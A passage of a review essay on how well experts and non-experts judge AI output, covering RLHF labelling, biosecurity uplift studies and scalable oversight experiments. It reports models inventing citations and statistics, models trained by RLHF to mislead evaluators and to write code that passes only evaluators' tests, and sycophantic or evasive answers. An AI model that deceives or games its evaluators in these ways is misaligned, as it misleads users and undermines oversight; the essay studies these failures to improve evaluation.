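All ten scientists found places where the system had misunderstood their work. One asked what a diffractive optic is and received a technical-sounding answer that listed reflection, refraction and absorption alongside diffraction. The scientist pointed out that such a device works by diffraction, as its name suggests, but an outsider could easily have accepted the answer.

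Yet only one of the ten scientists set out to check whether the system's citations were correct. Another noticed a false citation because it got the scientist's own name wrong. The researchers then gave everyone a checklist of 34 questions, and more of the scientists found invented citation details. The paper's table lists eight who did so at this stage, but its text names only five.

The checklist may not explain all of the improvement, because the scientists were also looking at the answers for a second time. They also found the process tiring. The system used Mixtral-8x7B, a small and now old model, so we can't infer much about current systems from the number of errors. But better models won't necessarily change people's habit of not checking references. The First Proof referees, who were explicitly asked to find errors, all caught the theorem that ChatGPT had invented and attributed to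 a real paper. The NASA scientists' failure to check references may therefore have depended more on what they thought they were looking for than on what they knew.

### What insiders see that benchmarks miss

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had researchers judge a much larger piece of AI work. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question. An author from each original team then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

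Ordinary conference review would have been a weaker test. NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, so a test of those skills alone would have made them look like capable researchers. But the authors who graded the papers gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, meaning reject and strong reject. One agent had tried a few ways to detect when a model's data had changed, then concluded that no method of that kind could work. Its grader called this "a huge leap". The other grader complained that dense, hedged writing obscured what the agent had done.

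AI reviewers found many of the same faults. The agents repeatedly sent their drafts to another AI for review, and it never recommended acceptance. Its final review of one paper criticised the hand-picked examples, as the human grader did. But the AI reviewer mixed the fatal problems with many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. It also mostly gave the papers a "weak reject", a milder verdict than the authors'. The authors' advantage was therefore more in knowing which faults mattered most than in spotting them.

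The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Any of these could have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Because both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the graders would have recognised a good one. They did credit the literature reviews, among other things, and the agents' initial hypotheses, which resembled their own early ideas.

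## Reward labels from experts and from crowds

A labeller's misjudgment of a chatbot's answer can spread further than a reviewer's misjudgment of a paper, because the developer may train the mistake into the model, which can then repeat it to everyone who asks a similar question. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes its simplest form in four steps. People rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developer combines their rankings. A second model, the reward model, learns from the rankings to score any answer. Further training then makes the original model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

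### How preferences become a reward

Developers commonly turn choices into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of answers A and B, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) converts the difference r_A − r_B into the probability that judges choose A. Equal rewards give 50%. If the probability is p, then r_A − r_B = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

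Suppose a question has a right answer and a polished wrong one, and judges prefer the wrong one 60% of the time. The fitted reward favours the wrong answer by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. More labels only make that estimate more certain:

| Labels collected | Fitted advantage of the wrong answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.01 to 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 to 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.37 to 0.45 |

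If judges pick the right answer 60% of the time, the reward favours that answer by the same amount, and individual mistakes average out. A majority vote of 101 such judges would be right about 98% of the time, compared with about 2% if each judge were right only 40% of the time.

Training then exaggerates the difference. Developers usually penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. With the standard penalty, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of the wrong answer by e^(0.41 ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a model that started out giving each answer half the time would end up giving the wrong one 98% of the time. Real training stops short of the optimum, but it can still turn a modest bias among judges into a strong bias in the model.

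Adding experts helps more when they are more accurate. If experts pick the right answer 90% of the time and the crowd 40%, the reward favours the right answer once experts supply more than a fifth of the labels. If the experts' accuracy drops to 55%, they must supply more than two-thirds, so a small group of them can no longer correct the crowd's bias.

A real reward model also scores answers that nobody has labelled, so it has to learn general features. If polish predicts the judges' choices, the reward model may favour polish in unlabelled answers too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which preference data similarly biases the reward and makes the trained model agree uncritically with users more often.

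### Confident tone and crowd labels

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether tone affects how many errors judges notice. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously and uncertainly. The tasks included news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowd workers, all native English speakers with perfect approval ratings on earlier jobs, marked the errors. The researchers then carefully marked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

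The crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, especially when the answer sounded assertive. The researchers found slightly fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, partly because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. But the crowd workers reported more errors in the cautious answers, seemingly because they treated hesitation as a sign of error.

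Assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality (0.68), although good answers may sound more assertive. In a related test, refusing to answer lowered the overall score far more than a factual error did. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, because the crowd workers in that test marked down answers to the wrong question more than 97% of the time.

Both groups in this comparison judged the same items, but the "experts" were the researchers, who had no stated training in the subjects and knew what they were testing. They may have found more errors only because they took more care. The studies of translation and health answers compared novices with people who had relevant training. Those experts also noticed faults that novices missed, but the output came from models that are now old.

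Crowd workers also differ greatly from each other. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset in which 4,048 workers had judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. Workers' agreement with the gold labels ranged from 9% to 100%. The researchers' method estimates each worker's reliability during training and gives less weight to unreliable workers. On three datasets of this kind, it beat the best available alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. However, the researchers had built the test pools from the most and least accurate workers, which gives the method more to correct.

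The method treats a worker's mistakes as random guesses, so it is well suited to noise but much less suited to the 60% example. If most workers preferred polish, the model would probably learn that preference and rate the dissenting expert as unreliable.

### Training a model to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training a model for approval affects human judges. They used two small models, each on a task with known answers. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

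Thirty-five freelancers judged the answers to questions about passages. They were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and had three minutes per question. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which is more than most people can read in that time. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. They had ten minutes each and could write and run their own tests.

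| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Model trained on human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Model trained on votes from a public chatbot site | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, but evaluators approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first condition, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, so they would have done better by guessing. Evaluators checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

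After training, the question-answering model produced more consistent arguments and more convincing fabricated evidence. For a passage about free access to research journals, it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, which an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators with different levels of training, so the study shows that false acceptance rose but not whether the expert advantage changed.

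The cause of that rise is in dispute. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the training code cut each passage to about 480 tokens. According to GPT-4o, the shortened passage lacked the information needed to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models did not see the passage. Neither they nor the model they trained could learn much about which answers were right, so the easiest way to earn reward was to sound right. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators also work without all the facts, but their paper had not mentioned the limit.

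Chandna and colleagues repeated the condition based on public votes, using the newer Llama 3.1 and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the newer model but cut the passages as before, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, but it stayed close to chance, so the model was still earning reward for something other than being right. They attribute all of the original problem to the missing text, but the run with cut passages suggests that the change of model, or one of their smaller changes, also mattered.

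The newer experiment did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. The original figures are therefore a sound measurement of how people responded to those particular models, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces models like them. The newer experiment also provides little evidence about current models, because it used Llama 3.1, which is from 2024.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of answers after RLHF, substantially more than before. In a marketplace scenario, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

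### Professionals who take an hour per comparison

Better judges with more time should produce better labels. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on work from 44 occupations. Professionals from the relevant occupation compared the AI's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. The experts OpenAI recruited for the project needed at least four years' experience and averaged 14. Each comparison took over an hour.

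Even so, two professionals agreed only 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. If every pair has a better version, nobody calls a tie and graders make independent mistakes, then two graders who each pick the better version with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². That equals 71% when p is about 82%, but also when p is about 18%, so the agreement rate alone cannot show whether the professionals usually picked the better version or the worse one. Their experience is a good reason to believe they usually picked the better one, but it is not a measurement of how often they did.

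Other professionals then reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of these ratings, they thought GPT-5's version was better. Most often, they judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated it bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time, including about 3% catastrophic. A plain preference label records all of these losses the same way, so a reward model trained on such labels would not learn that insulting a customer is much worse than leaving out a useful detail.

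Appearance also influenced the professionals. Claude Opus 4.1 came first overall and did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. Giving GPT-5 a long prompt, mostly about checking its formatting, raised its win rate by five percentage points. This is not necessarily bias, because clients care how a slide looks, but a developer who wants labels about correctness has to ask the professionals to judge that specifically.

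Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) built *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test for reward models that handle images, and paid subject experts $250 an hour to judge answers. In pilot rounds, the experts were unanimous on correctness 61% of the time. Unanimity rose to 75% after the researchers instructed them to focus on major errors and omissions and ignore ambiguous complaints, such as whether a puddle on a garage floor was water or oil. Some of that gain may have come from asking an easier question, so it doesn't prove that the experts became more accurate.

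The experts also caught errors that an answer key would have missed. They read worked solutions to exam and mathematics questions that ended in the correct answer, and the researchers discarded 40% of these solutions because the reasoning was flawed. A developer who rewarded only correct final answers would have rewarded the discarded solutions too.

Expert labels are expensive. In a study by Patwardhan and colleagues, professionals took an average of 109 minutes to review a piece of work, which costs about $86 at typical wages. At that rate, 10,000 labels would cost about $860,000.

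### Asking experts for a rubric

Developers can save much of that cost by having experts write a rubric for a model to apply, as physicians did for HealthBench. The model can use a rubric that took an afternoon to write to score millions of answers, and each answer's total points can serve as its reward. Writing a rubric also lets an expert decide what matters before seeing a polished answer, separate facts from style, and subtract points for dangerous mistakes.

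A rubric covers only what its author thought to include. Suppose a tenant asks whether her landlord can keep her deposit. A lawyer's rubric gives three points for citing the right law, three for the deadline to make a claim, two for mentioning the exception for damage and two for advising her to keep records. An answer that mentions all four but wrongly concludes that the exception applies to her scores 10 out of 10, while one that only tells her, correctly, to claim by Friday under the right law scores 6. Training on this rubric would teach the model to mention all four items, whether or not its advice was right. The lawyer could add a criterion for the conclusion, but might not think of it until seeing an answer like the first one.

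The reward in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues was in effect a rubric with two items. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's tests. The trained model also wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests. Cuts to the training data may have contributed, since the program limited the length of the model's code. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. A more complete rubric can therefore solve much of the problem, but few professions have anything comparable to a full set of program tests.

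*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) argues that experts remain necessary for writing such standards. In the team's method, senior professionals first explain their verdicts on real AI answers in long interviews. The team turns the explanations into written rules, other experts apply the rules to a set of examples, and engineers adjust an AI judge until it gives similar verdicts. The team tried this on AI answers about the news. Most of its members work at Forum AI, which builds evaluation systems of this kind.

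Two experts applying the rules agreed well on what type of source an answer cited, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 (0 means chance-level agreement). Alpha was 0.72 for whether an answer was politically neutral and 0.65 for which way it leaned, the latter just below the team's minimum of 0.67. The AI judge matched the experts' final verdicts fairly closely.

These figures show that people can apply the rules consistently, but the rules could still be wrong. Under one debatable rule, a model fails on neutrality if it refuses a user's request to argue for a side. The team had not yet validated its judge of factual accuracy, where an answer key independent of the panel would be easiest to find.

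Goldfarb and colleagues say that non-specialists cannot reliably judge such answers, but they didn't give the rules to any non-specialists, so their results don't show that applying the rules takes an expert. An ordinary reader with a clear definition might recognise a state-controlled broadcaster just as well as a former diplomat.

Their best evidence is a comparison of an expert-guided judge with two AI coding agents that wrote their own rules. The expert-guided judge agreed much better with the experts about which sources were bad, with a kappa of 0.79 against 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents. However, the expert panel had defined what counted as a bad source, and the agents had to guess the definition. The expert-guided judge had also been adjusted repeatedly against expert labels, while the agents saw no labels and revised their work once. A fairer test would give the same labels and number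 of revisions to a judge whose rules came from novices. Even the expert-guided judge's rankings of whole answers matched the experts' only loosely, with a correlation of 0.37.

The paper also argues that AI companies cannot credibly grade their own products. That is a good argument for using independent judges, but those judges don't have to be experts.

### Facts, standards and decisions

Whether labellers need expertise depends on what the developer wants from them. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Labellers may extend the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider, they may provide evidence about something, or they may have authority to decide how a model should behave because they represent the public. His examples lead to very different choices of labeller:

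| Question | What the labels supply | Suitable labellers |
|---|---|---|
| Is this dose of medication correct? | Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise |
| Is it offensive to repeat a rude word from a song? | Evidence about a community's standards | A representative sample |
| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Authority to decide | A random or representative group |
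| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | The developer's preferences, extended to new cases | People who can predict the developer's choices |

Judging an answer to the election question involves both checking a fact and making a decision. Someone who knows the evidence can check who won, but a political scientist has no special right to decide for everyone else whether a chatbot should answer. The psychiatrists' dispute over whether a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI also combines a factual question with a decision about what chatbots should do.

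If 60% of labellers prefer the wrong dose, the reward contains an error that better-informed labellers could correct. But if 60% prefer a cheerful tone, the reward accurately reflects what most of them like, and replacing them with experts would make it less accurate. Training on that reward may still produce a model that is cheerful 98% of the time, which would serve the other 40% badly.

Developers often mix these roles. Coyne points to OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they generally rejected labellers who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That screening makes sense if labellers are stand-ins for the researchers, but on a medical question it could reject a doctor who was right when the researchers were wrong. The researchers also told labellers to check that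 outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whose idea of harm to use.

He recommends labelling different qualities separately, with experts checking facts and representative groups settling contested choices. The developer must then weigh factual errors against offensive remarks, and he leaves open whether experts, the public or the developer should set those weights.

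## Biologists as red-teamers and as the human baseline

Before releasing a powerful model, some AI developers hire biologists to find out whether it could help someone cause a disaster. As red-teamers, the biologists think up questions and scenarios to try on the model. They also judge whether its answers would help someone with bad intentions, and they take written tests themselves so that developers can compare the model's score with a human one. Skill at one of these three jobs doesn't guarantee skill at another.

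Developers mainly want to know the model's uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with only the internet.

### Novices with models against experts without them

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much language models helped novices on eight sets of written and computer-based tasks. Most of the researchers came from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Some used leading models from mid-2025, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others used only the internet.

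Novices were just over 17% accurate with models and about 5% accurate without them, a ratio of roughly three and a half. The paper's headline claim that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is based on a ratio of odds. On one long task, models gave no measurable benefit, perhaps because the researchers had given everyone the key published paper.

The novices with models beat experts without them on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The novices scored 41% to the experts' 31% on a test about human pathogens, and 28% to 22% on a virology test. The experts scored higher on molecular biology, 33% to 25%.

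Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues, while novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The study also had no group of experts using models, so it can't show whether training in biology still helps when everyone has a model.

Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On molecular biology, the models averaged 49%, almost twice the novices' score. Some novices may have asked poor questions or picked weaker models, but others probably saw the right answer and didn't recognise it. About 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Novices with models were also overconfident, and were right about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% sure.

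The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on which novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. However, a few participants had found the questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

### The expert score as a danger threshold

Developers use expert scores as warning thresholds. Anthropic treats a model's result on the virology test as notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%. The scores below come from Zhang and colleagues and from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The test settings differed somewhat between these sources.

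| Who took the virology test | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5% |
| Experts with the internet only | 22% |
| Novices with mid-2025 models | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 57% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 58% |

The experts' score of 22% understates how well they judged individual statements. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a participant gets credit only for identifying every true one. Someone who judged each of six statements correctly 78% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get the whole question right only 22% of the time.

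A threshold set at the average expert score was informative while models scored below it. Recent models score more than twice that average, so passing the threshold no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a less dangerous one. The molecular biology results also show that a model's own score does not measure how much of its knowledge a novice could use.

The expert score also measures how well experts answer questions, not how well they judge answers. Zhang and colleagues write that "even human experts can no longer reliably evaluate LLM performance", but their experts never graded a model's answer. Experts who score lower than a model on a test may also struggle to grade its answers, since it is hard to grade an answer you could not have given. But checking an answer can be easier than producing one, especially for someone who can look up a source.

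### The same generation of models in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested uplift with real equipment. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with or without models for 39 four-hour sessions. Participants attempted five laboratory tasks that stood in for parts of a more dangerous process. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

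The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models managed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the intermediate steps. The models therefore probably helped a little, but the 3.5-fold gain on the written tasks lies above the 95% interval.

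Both studies used roughly the same models, so outdated models can't explain the difference. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise wrong or incomplete answers, or to think of the right follow-up question. One result fits this explanation well. On a task where models often recommended the wrong materials, people with models submitted their first requests sooner than the internet group but asked for the right materials about as often. But no experts took part, so the trial can't show whether an expert would have caught the bad advice.

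A written test also leaves out part of the task, because the expert who wrote it has already identified the problem and described it in the correct technical terms. In a laboratory, a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to the model, and carry out the advice by hand. Some of the necessary skills, such as keeping samples free of contamination or seeing whether cells look healthy, are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture to one.

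A lack of practical skill was not always the obstacle that specialists expected. People traditionally learn to grow cells from a mentor, so the researchers had thought novices would find it difficult. But 55% of the internet group succeeded, as did 69% of those with models.

Experts also misjudged the main outcome. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks. The second figure was about five times too high. The survey did not include ordinary people, so it can't show whether expertise made the forecasts better or worse. But an expert who rates a model's answer as dangerous is making a similar forecast about what a less skilled person could do with it.

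### How Anthropic weighs expert opinion

Anthropic's system cards rely heavily on such ratings. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, more than a dozen specialists worked through threatening scenarios with the model and scored its uplift from 0 to 4. A 0 meant the model added nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, a 2 meant it saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant it gave rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The median score was 2. Two biologists gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

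Most of these specialists thought the model had helped them reach a largely feasible plan. In a separate trial, ten biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had up to 16 hours with the model, and independent graders found critical shortcomings in every plan. Anthropic concluded that the model amplifies abilities people already have. That is plausible, but the specialists judged their own plans while independent graders judged the biologists' plans, so some of the gap may be due to who did the judging.

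Several of the specialists found that the model helped most in the areas they knew least about. One of them warned that this impression might arise partly because errors are harder to recognise outside one's own field. If so, experts' high ratings of the model in unfamiliar areas are less reliable than their ratings in areas they know well.

In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, non-expert teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of their plans, but Anthropic says stress-testing found critical gaps in every plan. People can be right that a model helped them a lot and still have a plan that wouldn't work.

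The same card describes a defensive exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist outperformed all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had nullified the specialists' advantage. But if specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five, so the result is mainly evidence against a large specialist advantage. Every team also had the model, so the exercise did not measure how the two kinds of team would have compared without it.

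When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, the specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Anthropic attributes this to generalists having largely caught up. The graders may also have missed real differences, since a model can make a weak plan read like a strong one. Nobody carried out the plans to check. The specialists noticed some things the model missed, such as a trade-off between genes that act on connected pathways.

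Mythos 5.1 also passed most of Anthropic's automated biology tests, and on a genetic sequence design task it matched some of the best people in the American labour market. Anthropic nevertheless decided that the model did not reach its higher danger threshold, which applies to models that could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. This was mainly because people who had worked with the model found few original ideas, overoptimistic plans, poor strategic judgement and errors that took expertise to catch.

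Some of those errors would be hard for a novice to notice. Mythos 5.1 almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misrepresented what a real paper had found. Anthropic also observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. This directly supports an expert advantage, although the card includes no counts.

Two chemists rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third found it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. Each had rated scenarios they developed with the model, so the third chemist may have seen worse answers, asked worse questions or applied a stricter standard. Having all three rate the same answers would help separate these explanations, as it did for the psychiatrists. Developers could also mix in plans with known flaws, like the planted samples in forensic proficiency tests, and count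 how many each expert catches.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the chemical and biological section, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but says it relies too much on subjective ratings. It estimates that fewer than ten experts might have taken part, and objects that no third party checked the result. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the same card, says the evaluations have drifted from formal tests to "largely vibe checks" because models keep passing the formal ones.

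That criticism is fair, but going back to the old scores would not solve the problem. The laboratory trial showed how far written tests can overstate practical help, so Anthropic has good reason to give those tests less weight. Its experts may well be right about the model's weaknesses, but outsiders can't tell how much to trust their ratings without a record of how often such experts have been right before.

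### Who thinks of more things to try

Experts might be most valuable as red-teamers if they think of problems that a novice never would. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) argued that experts from different fields must supply the first examples before anyone can automate red-teaming, because a new field has no earlier data to learn from. This is one person's opinion, and there are few measurements.

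Jung and Na (2026), in *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, had language models play expert and novice users of a chatbot, such as a technology executive or an art student. The experts raised 114 categories of issue and the novices raised 60. The conversations covered everyday subjects such as software, shopping and health, and none of the tasks concerned dangerous biology. In one example, the executive complained that the chatbot had ignored a specific error code, while a student found the same answer clear and easy to follow.

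The study used eight expert personas and seven novice ones, but the extra expert accounts for little of the gap. An eighth judge would add only about 10% more discoveries, by the study's own estimate of how discoveries grow with the number of judges. More seriously, nobody checked whether the issues were real. The personas also reflect a language model's portrayal of experts, which may differ from how experts behave. In a smaller test where a weaker model played the personas, the difference between the scores that expert and novice personas gave almost disappeared.

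Of the human raters Jung and Na recruited, 41% said the AI judges had found issues they had missed, while 19% said the reverse. But the study did not compare human experts with human novices.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them carried out by people ranging from crowd workers to licensed professionals. The review lists expertise as one of thirteen ways the exercises differed, but does not compare what experts and novices found. In their own experiment with AI attackers, Feffer and colleagues changed only the instructions and found that details such as length and whether examples were included predicted how many attacks succeeded. If doctors take part in one exercise and crowd workers in another, a difference in findings might therefore come from the instructions.

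The closest human comparison is in the Mythos 5.1 card. Anthropic gave some of its in-house science fellows instructions similar to the experts'. Graders rated the fellows' plans as only marginally feasible, whereas the experts had rated their own as largely feasible. The fellows said they needed their own subject knowledge to ask the model useful questions. This suggests knowledge helps people get more out of a model, but the exercise did not measure how many different problems each group found.

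## Experiments in helping a judge who knows less than the model

Specialists are expensive, and on some questions even they know less than the model. Scalable oversight is research on ways to help people supervise AI systems that are more knowledgeable or capable than they are, usually by giving the judge AI assistance. If such a method worked, a novice with assistance would judge nearly as well as an expert without it.

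### Sandwiching

Testing such a method requires a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021 and called it sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help until they think they have succeeded. The experts check the results only after that. If they find mistakes, the researchers change the method and start again.

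For example, people with no medical training might try to make a model give only sound medical advice, without consulting doctors or textbooks. Doctors would then review the advice. The researchers hope to find a method that works on the first attempt, because with a future model there may be no doctor able to catch its mistakes.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early, simplified version of this kind of experiment. Participants chatted with a model while answering multiple-choice questions, and their answers were checked against an answer key instead of by experts. Some questions came from exams in specialised subjects. Others were about a story of about 5,000 words and had a five-minute limit.

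| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than both people alone and the model alone. But each result comes from only four people, and the researchers had excluded a fifth person from each group because they scored well above the model unaided (84% in one group and 89% in the other). Using the model also made participants overconfident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy reached only 75%.

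In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to get an exam question right if they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. They suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. The result doesn't prove this, because harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. If they are right, the benefit will disappear once a model knows everything the person knows.

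In one experiment, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model was right 75% of the time. After talking to it, participants were right 71% of the time, significantly less than if they had always accepted its answer. Some participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which helped them when the model was wrong but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. In a second study, researching online made people more confident in a model's answers, including the wrong ones.

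If no expert can check the results, researchers can't complete the last step of sandwiching. They can see what the non-experts concluded and how sure they were, but not whether they were right. They have to test the method on a task with known answers and assume that it works equally well on the one they care about. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, suggest testing on research problems that people solved after the model's training data ended. In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check a proof.

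*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes relying on narrow specialists who can't identify the right answer but can rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure it isn't the heart. Such judgments can be used to estimate a model's accuracy without anyone knowing the right answers. Suppose every question has four options and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the model is wrong, it will choose the excluded option a third of the time, so if it chooses the excluded option on 10% of questions, it is wrong on about 30%. But if specialists exclude only the most obviously wrong options, the model will rarely choose them and will look more accurate than it is.

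### AI critics

An AI critic reads an answer and lists its faults. A judge may be able to confirm a fault the critic points out, even one the judge would never have found alone.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model on critiques that people had written. Labellers then looked for faults in summaries of long texts, including some summaries whose human writers had planted a fault. Some labellers worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. Labellers found 27% of the planted faults on their own and 45% with the model's critiques.

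The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether the labellers' other objections were valid. They accepted 73% of objections from labellers working alone and 71% from labellers who had the critic. Because labellers with the critic raised more objections, these figures imply that the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. All of these summaries contained a fault, so the check doesn't show how often a critic would lead someone to reject a perfect summary.

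In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the judges were contractors who reviewed code for OpenAI and had a median of five years' experience with Python. Some of them inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT. Others reviewed the programs, spending about 50 minutes on each, and caught substantially fewer of the bugs than OpenAI's critic model, CriticGPT.

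One program was supposed to open only files in a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only that the file's path began with those characters, so a file in "/safedir2" would have passed. CriticGPT pointed out this bug but exaggerated the seriousness of other issues in the same program.

The researchers also compared critiques of programs in which other contractors had already noticed natural errors. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 63% of the time. They preferred critiques by people working with CriticGPT to critiques by people working alone 60% of the time. Adding a person to CriticGPT did not make its critiques more complete, but it reduced the number of invented bugs and trivial complaints. People working alone had the fewest of these, and McAleese and colleagues describe CriticGPT's rate of them as still quite high.

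The reviewers' main weakness was writing short reviews. Lack of knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, came second, and the difficulty of the bugs came third. CriticGPT therefore seems to have made up more for a lack of thoroughness than for a lack of expertise.

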